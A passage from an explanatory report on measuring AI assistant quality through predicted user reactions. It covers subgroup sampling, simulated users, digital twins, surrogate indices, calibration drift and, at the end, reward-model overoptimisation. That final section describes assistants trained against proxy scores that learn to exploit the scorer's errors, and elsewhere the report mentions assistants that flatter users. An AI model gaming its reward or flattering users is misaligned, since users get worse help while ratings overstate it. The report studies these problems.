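- The maker has no ratings for the task, or only ratings from people unlike its users.

If the maker still has to release a version, it can keep the current one or choose based on price and speed, as long as it doesn't claim that users prefer the version it chose.

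## Estimating results for groups of people who are rarely sampled

A version that pleases users on average can still serve some of them badly. Suppose people over 70 make up 5% of the invented assistant's users and tend to thank it even when it hasn't helped. The state model treats thanks as a sign of satisfaction, so it overstates these users' satisfaction by a full point. It understates everyone else's by 0.05 points. Since 5% of 1.0 is about the same as 95% of 0.05, the errors nearly cancel, and the maker's overall figure is almost exactly right despite the large error for older users.

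The maker can't discover this from the model's scores. If a contented older user and a merely polite one write the same messages, the model gives them the same score with the same confidence, and only their ratings differ. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites evidence of such errors from a study in which language models coded interviews and their errors varied with the interviewee's refugee status, gender and education.

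A random sample of 400 raters contains about 20 people over 70. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, their average rating has a standard error of 1.2/√20, or 0.27, and a margin of error of more than half a point. If the maker *oversamples* the group, by inviting its members at a higher rate until 100 have answered, the standard error drops to 0.12.

This makes the overall average only slightly less precise. With 100 ratings from people over 70 and 300 from everyone else, its standard error rises from 0.060 to 0.066. When calculating that average, the maker has to weight each group by its true share of users, just as it weighted volunteers' ratings by response rate.

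Oversampling also makes it easier to test the state model on the group. If the model overstates older users' satisfaction by 0.3 points, a test with 20 ratings would find a statistically significant error only about a third of the time, while a test with 100 would find one about nine times in ten. The maker should choose which groups to test in advance, because testing 20 groups at the usual 5% level produces one false alarm on average, even if the model is accurate for all of them. More ratings won't remove the bias if the older people who answer are happier than those who don't. Hong and Potteiger's comparison of surveyed and unsurveyed customers may have the same problem.

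### One simulated customer for everybody

Evaluators who use simulated users often build one kind to represent everyone. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared such a simulator with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The participants played customers in retail tasks from τ-bench, which Zhou and colleagues also used. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. The other participants were all aged 18 to 34. Each of the nine groups had about 40 people, except for AAVE speakers over 55, because the researchers could recruit only 22.

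Each person attempted four of 18 tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the agent five times on each candidate task with a customer simulated by GPT-4o, then took three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. The agent therefore averaged 50% with simulated customers. The table gives its success rate with each group of people, followed by the calibration error in brackets. As before, this is the average gap between simulated and human success rates, here calculated over the six simulated success rates.

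| Participants | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% (13.0) | 52.2% (11.3) | 52.1% (14.5) |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% (18.9) | 39.9% (21.6) | 33.4% (20.5) |
| India | 46.2% (18.9) | – | – |
| Nigeria | 43.7% (17.6) | – | – |
| Kenya | 43.5% (15.6) | – | – |

The agent succeeded on 50.6% of Standard American English speakers' tasks and 39.4% of AAVE speakers'. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap grew to 19 points among people over 55. Older speakers of Standard American English did slightly better than younger ones, so age alone wasn't a disadvantage. The differences between countries were not significant.

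The success rate for all American participants was 45.2%, fairly close to the simulator's 50%. But people completed 30.8% of the tasks that simulated customers never completed, and only 39.0% of those that simulated customers completed 60% of the time. These errors partly cancel in the average, so the calibration error, 15.1 points, was larger than the gap between the overall success rates.

The calibration errors are probably overstated for every group. A task that the agent would complete one time in five has a 33% chance of failing in all five runs, so some of the "0%" tasks were possible. Small samples also add error. With 40 people per group, even a perfect simulator would show an error of 4 or 5 points by chance, so the gap between Kenya and Nigeria is little evidence of a real difference. Neither problem explains the lower success rate of AAVE speakers.

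The study can't show that dialect caused that lower rate, because every AAVE speaker was Black and every speaker of Standard American English was white. Participants also classified their own everyday English, which may differ from how they typed to the agent. Some failures also had little to do with the agent. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated customers, and they blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones.

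The choice of simulator also affected the agent's measured success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who changed only the simulator could mistake the nearly 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

### Preferences between AI systems

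Groups can also disagree about which system is better. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, measured this with a framework called HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. They tested 28 models and collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group.

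Its statistical model gives each AI system a general skill, θ, and adjustments, u, for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. For systems A and B,

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where u is the sum of the three adjustments and ν reflects how readily people declare ties. Suppose A's skill is 0.2 higher and ν is 0.2. Then A wins 55% of comparisons and B wins 37%. If an older rater's adjustments favour B by 0.4, B comes out slightly ahead, by 47% to 44%. For the overall ranking, the researchers average the adjustments using each group's share of the census population.

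The adjustments come from *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall result, and pulls harder when the group has less data. The maker could do the same with its state model's errors. If errors typically vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.3, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, it would multiply a group's measured error by

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.9²/n)

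With 20 ratings the factor is 0.69, and with 100 it is 0.92. Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate across many groups, but it understates the error in an unusual group. With 20 ratings, the full-point error for people over 70 would appear as 0.69 points on average, so a larger sample is still needed.

Age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did. A system's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did better with older people. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

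Ranks exaggerate some of these differences, because many of the lower-ranked systems had scores too close to tell apart, and a small change in score could move them several places. People also chose their own topics, so the age groups may have disagreed partly because they were discussing different things. And because the model adds separate adjustments for age and ethnicity, it can't represent a pattern like the one in *Lost in Simulation*, where success fell with age in one group of Americans but not in the other. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to study participants, so they have an interest in showing that careful sampling matters. Still, their design lets an evaluator check whether a ranking holds for each group, which isn't possible with only an overall average.

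### Describing the group in a prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell a simulator whom to imitate, but the effect varies by group. Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulated customers a local name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, barely changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. An evaluator without human data from each group couldn't have known which prompts helped.

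Persona prompts often turn groups into caricatures. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with a large US survey. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that simulated members of the same group also give answers that are too similar on abortion and immigration.

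The direction of a difference is easier to predict than its size. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a purpose-built simulator got the direction of group differences right in 84.3% of cases, compared with the 50% that a simulator predicting no differences would score. A maker could use such predictions to decide which groups to sample first, but it shouldn't report them, or results from ImpactBench's simulated teenagers, as findings about real people.

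A simulator trained on a small human sample may still predict poorly within particular groups. The best simulator in *Beyond the Mean* (2026) had a correlation of 0.37 with individual answers across all 1,392 respondents, but only 0.17 among conservatives, 0.29 among independents and 0.22 among liberals. All three can be lower than the overall figure because that figure partly reflects how well the simulator predicts differences between the groups. A maker that wants to use prediction-powered inference for older users should therefore measure the state model's correlation among older users instead of relying on the overall correlation.

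### Interviews and past answers

A *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, using information that person has supplied. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults, which they later rebuilt with Claude Opus 5.5. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed surveys, economic games and five experiments. The researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the twin's information.

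The table shows how often the twins matched people's answers to 150 survey questions. The last three columns give the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-predicted groups.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Gap by education | Gap by political views | Gap by religious attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 6.9 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 4.0 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
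| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 2.7 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 3.5 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Predictions based on demographics were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, which was right 59.3% of the time. Interviews and surveys made the predictions much more accurate, and reduced the accuracy gaps by education and politics to about the size of the gaps in people's own consistency. The last row matters because a low score for a group doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstands it. The people whom the twins predicted worst, such as those who hadn't finished high school, also changed their own answers most.

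An evaluator usually needs to know whether a change to the assistant helps one group more than another. Park and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing the effects of their five experiments between groups, such as men and women or younger and older people. In 30 such comparisons, people showed two significant differences, about as many as chance would produce. Twins given interviews and surveys showed 12, 11 of them absent in people, and the differences between groups were typically 2.1 times as large as in people. Models given only demographics also showed 12, all absent in people, and the differences were typically 5.5 times as large.

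The researchers note that the human sample may have been too small to reveal some real differences. Even so, the richer information made the false differences smaller but not less common. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same experiments did better, with six differences of about 0.7 times the human size, but the maker of a new version wouldn't have those answers.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. It compared the twins' answers with those the same people gave in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy, measured as closeness on the answer scale, was 0.748 for the full twins, 0.746 for twins given only demographics, 0.734 for a model told nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The full twins were better at telling people apart, but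 their average correlation with people's answers was still only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographics.

The two studies' results probably differ because of the questions they asked. Many of Park and colleagues' questions concerned lasting attitudes and facts about people's lives, which an interview can reveal. In the economic games, where people had to make a choice, interviews and surveys didn't improve accuracy. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a Dutch panel. Using people's past answers brought the predicted distribution of responses closer to the real one, especially for stable attributes and values, but accuracy for individuals remained limited. A reaction to a new version of an assistant is more like a choice in a new situation than a lasting attitude.

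Peng and colleagues' twins also differed from people in ways that matter for evaluating AI. For example, they were more accepting of algorithmic hiring and found targeted advertising less intrusive. On average, the twins' mean answer to a question was 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 1/√n standard deviations, so the twins' estimate was about as accurate as asking eight people. The maker's 20 ratings from people over 70 would be more accurate than that. If the maker can persuade older tenants to do a two-hour interview, it can ask them to rate a conversation instead.

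### A person's own past ratings

Past ratings are closer to what the maker wants to predict than survey answers are. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* tested predictions based on past ratings, using 90 people who had rated 6,474 Chinese-language replies from AI assistants. To predict someone's ratings of replies about travel planning, for instance, a language model first read that person's ratings for other tasks, such as recipes and gifts. It then summarized what separated a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for that person and used the summary to score the new replies.

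The scores correlated at 0.36 with the held-out ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best judge given no information about the user. Much of the gain seems to come from information about how generously a person rates, because reusing ratings from similar past replies achieved 0.33. A correlation of 0.36 gives an r² of 0.13, below the 0.2 level at which Arawjo considers a judge hardly worth the effort.

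After scoring a person's replies, the method converts the scores so that their distribution matches that of the person's past ratings. This improves agreement with individual ratings. But if the maker applied it separately to each version, both versions would get nearly the same average, even if one was much worse. To compare assistants, the benchmark therefore uses a fixed reference distribution for each person, which preserves differences between the assistants.

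The participants were mostly students, and the method needs a history of ratings from each user, which people in groups that rarely give ratings are the least likely to have.

### Reward models that divide as people do

A different approach keeps disagreement visible without asking who disagrees. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models whose votes should divide as people's do. If 70% of people prefer the first of two replies, reward models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. They call such a set *pairwise calibrated* and measure its error as the average of

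(share of reward models' weight − share of people)²

If 70% of people prefer one of two replies, a single reward model that always picks the majority's reply has an error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Two models have no error if the one with a weight of 0.7 picks the majority's reply and the one with a weight of 0.3 picks the other. The researchers prove that the number of models needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In practice, they train each new model on the disagreement that the earlier ones fail to reproduce, then readjust the weights.

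On held-out prompts from four datasets, sets of two to four models generally had a lower error than any single model that votes for one side of each pair could achieve. The gains faded at about six models. One of the datasets used automatic scores instead of human votes, so only three of the tests concern people. The comparison also slightly favors the sets, because an ordinary reward model can give a probability instead of a vote. If 70% of people prefer one response, a single model that predicts 70% has no error either. The advantage of using several models is that each represents one consistent set of preferences.

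That may not help a small group. If people over 70 are 5% of raters and they alone prefer the second reply, ignoring them adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the error. Representing them therefore barely reduces the error that training minimises. Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove reward models that represent extreme views with little loss of calibration, and those removed could include one that represents an unusual minority.

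The method also cannot identify the people behind a vote. Suppose 30% of tenants dislike an assistant's advice on evictions and 30% dislike its advice on repairs. These could be the same people or two separate groups. Both cases produce the same votes on each pair of replies, so the maker cannot tell which is true, however many votes it collects. To learn whether older tenants are among the dissatisfied, the maker has to record each rater's age and ask enough people over 70.

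## Estimating long-term effects and keeping the model up to date

Even if every user of the invented assistant rated every conversation, the maker would learn only how people felt when the conversation ended. It may also want to know whether a new version improves tenants' wellbeing three months later. Since it can't wait that long to decide on the new version, it would have to predict their later wellbeing from early signals.

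Even if the maker cares only about satisfaction at the end of a conversation, a state model calibrated on last year's assistant and users may be miscalibrated for today's. The maker can fix this by collecting new ratings, but to estimate how a user will feel in three months, it needs data that follow the same people over time.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers often judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because measuring survival takes years. Tumour size is then a *surrogate* for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction.

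They need two datasets. For the maker, the first would be old data with users' early signals, such as first-week ratings, and the same users' wellbeing three months later. The second would be a new experiment that randomly gives users the current or the new version. It has run for only a week, so it contains the early signals but not the later wellbeing. The method has three steps:

1. In the old data, fit a model that predicts later wellbeing from the early signals and from facts the assistant can't change, such as age. Its prediction is the *surrogate index*.
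2. Calculate the index for every user in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average index under the current version from the average under the new one.

If S stands for the early signals, X for the fixed facts and Y for the later outcome, the index is the average outcome of people with the same signals and facts:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

With a linear regression and random assignment, the estimated long-term effect is

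Σ (coefficient of the signal in the old data) × (effect of the new version on the signal)

This equals the true effect under three conditions. W is the version a user gets, and P is the dataset the user belongs to. ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "among people with the same".

- *Unconfoundedness*: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the new experiment, where 0 and 1 mark what would happen to a user under the current and the new version. Random assignment guarantees this.
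- *Surrogacy*: W ⊥ Y | S, X in the new experiment. The version affects later wellbeing only through the early signals, and no hidden factor influences both the signals and wellbeing.
- *Comparability*: P ⊥ Y | S, X. The same early signals go with the same later wellbeing in both datasets.

The maker can't test surrogacy or comparability with these data, because it has no later measurement for anyone in the new experiment.

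### A higher rating without a benefit

Suppose that, in the old data, users whose problem the assistant solved rated it about 4 in the first week and rated their wellbeing at 7 out of 10 three months later. Users whose problem it didn't solve rated it about 2 and their wellbeing at 6. Each extra point of rating goes with about 0.5 points of wellbeing. The new version solves no more problems, but its warmer tone raises the average rating by 0.4. The index predicts that wellbeing will rise by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. The real gain is zero, because solving the problem was what raised both the ratings and the wellbeing.

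If some users also start talking to the warmer assistant instead of their friends, average wellbeing might fall by 0.1, even though the maker would predict a gain. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden factors can produce it in online services, with short-term engagement rising while long-term retention falls. The association between heart reactions and return visits on Meta's chatbot could mislead in the same way.

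Adding more signals makes the index safer. If the maker also records whether the assistant solved the problem, and ratings vary a little for unrelated reasons, the regression can separate the two signals. It would give a solved problem a coefficient of 1 and the rating a coefficient of 0, so it would correctly predict that warmth alone adds nothing. It would still miss the loss of 0.1 unless the maker also asked users how often they see their friends.

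*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) warns that an index credits early signals with the benefits of anything that happened to users between those signals and the later outcome. For example, if the maker once offered free legal advice to its most satisfied users, the old data would make first-week satisfaction look more valuable than it is.

### How well the index predicts

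Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up data. A randomised trial in Riverside had found that the programme raised average employment over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, they built an index from 13,725 people in three other places. With the index and the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, they estimated the nine-year effect at 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect in those six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was far too high because the programme's benefits faded.

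But with only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points. The researchers knew that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year result, which a team with a new product would not have. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared the index with the results of nine long trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and they suggest this was partly because important surrogates were missing. The index can therefore err in either direction.

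Online companies have the most practice with such predictions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that the short-run and long-run effects of a change seldom have opposite signs. The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. When Facebook turned off its clickbait filters for some users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. This exception may matter more than the general pattern for assistants that can flatter their users.

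The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome itself. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that decisions at Netflix based on a two-week surrogate index agreed with decisions based on two months of data in 95% of 200 tests. But about 79% of the two-month results weren't statistically significant, so a company that never launched anything would still have matched at least 79% of the two-month decisions. Of the changes Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% also had a significant positive result at two months, and it would have launched 65% of all the changes that had such a result.

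An index usually gives a narrower confidence interval than measuring the later outcome would. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this interval reflects only sampling error, not error from hidden factors. None of these tests involved a chatbot or measured whether its users felt better.

### Mood after a conversation and wellbeing after a month

Mood is an obvious early signal of wellbeing. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to a chatbot about topics such as gratitude or depression with 193 who wrote about the same topics in a journal. On a scale from 0 to 100, the chatbot users rated themselves happier afterwards on nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was largest for unhappy topics. A conversation lasted about five minutes and a journal entry about one, so some of the difference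 may come from the extra time chatbot users had to recover after describing something painful.

A better mood may not lead to better wellbeing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment that randomly assigned people to relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI systems. The relationship-seeking systems raised momentary mood by 2.53 percentage points (95% interval 1.37 to 3.69), though the benefit shrank with repeated use. After a month, the difference between the groups was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small effects. An index that used mood to estimate later emotional health would have predicted a benefit that didn't appear.

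Some effects last beyond a conversation, but not on every outcome. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the wellbeing app Flourish among students, found that those using the app fared better on positive emotions than a control group, but found no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. An evaluator therefore has to choose the later outcome as carefully as the early signal.

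### Emotional cues and what users report

In a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users and could compare the answers of about 400 with what classifiers found in their conversations. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional cues, such as affection or requests for support. This supports using the classifiers to describe groups, although the survey was voluntary. Because the comparison was made at a single time, it doesn't show that the cues predict how anyone will feel later.

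The platform data would also have given a misleading estimate of the effect of voice. Most of the classifiers detected cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in a four-week trial, voice users didn't clearly show more cues. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the full report of that trial, found the most emotional content in text conversations. The difference in the platform data probably arose because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice.

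The trial asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. It assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or topics of their choice. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. At the same level of use, people who used either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. These advantages faded among people who used ChatGPT longest each day.

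Practical conversations contained little emotion, but among heavy users they were associated with more emotional dependence than conversations on freely chosen topics. A state model that relies on emotional language could miss this dependence.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness could have come from the season or the holidays. It also did not measure dependence or problematic use until participants had used a chatbot for a week, so the starting values already include any effect of that week.

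### Time spent as an early signal

A company can record how much people use its assistant without asking them anything. In the trial, longer use was associated with a fall in socialising (correlation −0.22) and with more loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it more. The regressions adjusted for starting scores, but something else, such as a bad month at work, could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness.

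Heavy use had the opposite association among users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Users were also more satisfied with their relationships and left home more often.

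The numbers of active days, sessions and minutes each predicted these four outcomes, but explained only 0.58% to 1.15% of the variance that remained after accounting for people's starting scores. They explained up to 2.15% for a different outcome, the feeling of working with Ash towards shared goals. The number of messages didn't significantly predict any of the four measures of functioning.

A variable that explains little of the variance can still be associated with a noticeable average difference. Users with twenty more active days had life satisfaction about 0.5 points higher on average, as much as the average improvement in the whole group. But 1% of the variance is far too little to predict how a particular user will fare. The association also may not be causal, since people who were already improving may have found it easier to keep using the app.

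There was no control group, so the improvement may have little to do with Ash. People often look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would soon feel better anyway. The first and last life-satisfaction scores correlated at about 0.53. Given that correlation, if people like these usually average 6.0 and joined because their scores were temporarily low, we would expect them to recover to about 5.5 without any help. The study also included only people who completed the questionnaire at week four, and they used the app more than typical users. Two of its four authors work for the company that makes Ash, and the other two had received money from it.

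*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. More use went with better outcomes in one of these studies and worse outcomes in two. The products, users and periods differed, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to heavier use. An evaluator can't assume that heavier use is a good or a bad sign until an experiment on its own product has shown which it is.

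People's starting scores predict their later functioning much better than usage does. In the Ash study, they explained 27% to 37% of the variation. But they don't show which version is better, because users give them before either version has had any effect. In an experiment, starting scores make the comparison more precise, but the maker can detect a version's effect only in signals that the version can change.

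### Three kinds of drift

A calibration describes how scores relate to ratings at a particular time. This relationship can drift for three reasons, and each needs a different response.

**The AI system changes.** If an update makes the assistant apologise more warmly, the state model may immediately start to overestimate satisfaction. The assistant's maker knows the dates of its own updates, but it may not hear about every change a supplier makes to the underlying language model. It needs new ratings to check whether the old correction still works.

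**Different people use the AI system, or the same people use it for different things.** In the earlier example with volunteer raters, the state model overstated satisfaction by 1.0 point in disputes with landlords and 0.2 points elsewhere. If disputes grow from 38% to 60% of conversations, the average overstatement rises from about 0.5 points to about 0.7, even though the model scores each conversation as before. The maker can see this change in the log and update the weights without collecting new ratings, unless the new users also differ in ways the log doesn't record.

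**The meaning of a rating can change over time.** Users may expect more after trying a better assistant elsewhere, or a redesigned rating button may attract different answers. Ratings can also shift just because users gain experience. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more useful with each session, whether or not it was personalised. They also followed its advice more often. A developer could mistake a similar rise in ratings for an improvement in its product.

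Recalibration makes the scores match the new ratings, but it doesn't show why the ratings changed. If users expect more and are less satisfied, the lower scores are right. If only the rating button changed, the maker would report a fall in satisfaction that didn't happen. To help find the cause, the maker can keep the old version in service for a small random share of users. If their ratings fall too, the cause is the users or the rating process, not the new version. When the maker redesigns the rating button, it can show the old and new designs to random halves of its users for a few weeks.

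Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate index learned from old experiments on notifications can also go out of date as the notifications change. Short experiments overrepresent heavy users, because people who visit once a month may not appear during a one-week test.

### A maintenance routine

The maker can catch most of these problems with a small, ongoing sample of user ratings. Each month, it asks randomly chosen users for a rating until it has 100, and sends reminders so that the ratings don't come only from the most enthusiastic users. It doesn't train the state model on these ratings.

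It then compares the average residual (rating minus calibrated score) with that of the original calibration sample of 400, which was zero. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the change since then is

√(0.9²/100 + 0.9²/400) = 0.10

The margin of error is therefore about 0.20 points. A shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.28 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

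| New ratings | Shift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 300 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 |

One month's sample would almost certainly reveal an error of 0.4, like the one that the candidate's warm apologies caused in an earlier example. It would detect a shift of 0.2 only about half the time, and a shift of 0.1 about one time in six. The maker should therefore also check the last three months together, because a drift of 0.05 a month is too small to detect at first but adds up to 0.3 in half a year. Even with unlimited new ratings, the maker couldn't reliably detect a shift below about 0.13, because the 400 original ratings also have sampling error.

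With monthly checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is more than one in three. A sensible response to a first alarm is to collect another 200 ratings and recalibrate only if they confirm the shift.

The maker should also check the correlation between scores and ratings, which can fall while the average residual stays at zero. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If the measured correlation is 0.65, the 95% interval is about 0.52 to 0.75. The maker should also look at residuals separately for high and low scores, and for groups it chose in advance, pooling several months of data for small groups.

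Some events justify a new calibration sample without waiting for an alarm:

- an update to the assistant's language model or instructions (Bodhwani and colleagues also advise a new audit after a configuration change)
- a change to the language model or prompt behind the state model
- a new wording, scale or position for the rating request
- a launch in another country or language, or for a new kind of task
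- a sharp rise in the share of scores outside the range of the calibration sample

If the maker only wants this month's average satisfaction, it can apply prediction-powered inference to the month's 100 ratings and all the unrated conversations, without the old calibration. At a correlation of 0.65, the margin of error is about 0.18 points, whatever has drifted since last year.

A surrogate index takes longer to check because the maker has to wait for the later outcome. The maker can keep a random group of users on the old version for three months and then ask both groups about their wellbeing. With this data, the maker can use a test described by Athey and colleagues, predicting the later outcome from the early signals, the fixed facts and the version. If the version still helps predict the outcome, the early signals have missed part of its effect.

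Such experiments need many people. If wellbeing varies as much as life satisfaction did among Ash users, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, the maker needs roughly 2,650 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 points. Adjusting for starting scores reduces this to about 1,900 if they predict later scores as well as they did among Ash users. The maker can't run an experiment this large for every update, but Sigerson and colleagues' experts thought that even a few long experiments were worthwhile, because otherwise a company can't tell whether its index works.

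## Training AI systems on predicted human reactions

A developer that trusts its state model to evaluate an assistant may also want to use the model's scores as a reward, training the assistant to write replies that score higher. The state model's errors matter much more in this use. When the developer evaluates a finished assistant, the state model overrates some replies and underrates others, and the errors partly cancel. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, whether users like them or the state model merely overrates them, so the errors shift towards overrating.

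Suppose users' satisfaction with the possible replies to a question has a standard deviation of 1, and the state model's errors have the same standard deviation and nothing to do with satisfaction. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because half of its lead comes from error. If satisfaction and error both follow a bell curve,

expected real advantage = advantage in score × Var(satisfaction) / [Var(satisfaction) + Var(error)]

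Random error like this makes the gain in satisfaction smaller than predicted, but satisfaction still rises with the score. Satisfaction falls only if the errors grow faster than quality among the highest-scoring replies. This could happen if users like one cheerful goodbye and the state model gives a higher score to replies with three.

### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* means optimising a proxy so far that the real outcome gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops. Their experiments would have needed a huge number of human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score rose, peaked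 and fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

They measured optimisation strength by *KL divergence*, written d here. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the optimised model's outputs. If a model used to end half its replies with a cheerful goodbye and now ends 72% of them that way, with no other change, d is 0.10. The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which gives d = log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0.19 for the best of two and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

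For this method, the large model's score followed

gain = α√d − βd

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict those up to 60,000. *Reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores, followed a similar curve, with √d × (α − β log √d). It needed far more divergence for the same gain, so a value of d that is safe for one method says little about another.

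Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging the results.

More data helps, but slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M:

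gain ∝ √min(log M, d), roughly

Once d exceeds about log M, there is no more information about preferences for further optimisation to use. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, which raises √log M by only about 40%, and the best gains fitted the formula closely. For the smallest reward models, a curve in log M fitted almost as well, so it is less certain that the gains follow the square root than that they grow slowly. These researchers, too, used a large reward model in place of people.

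### Forecasting the gain from human ratings

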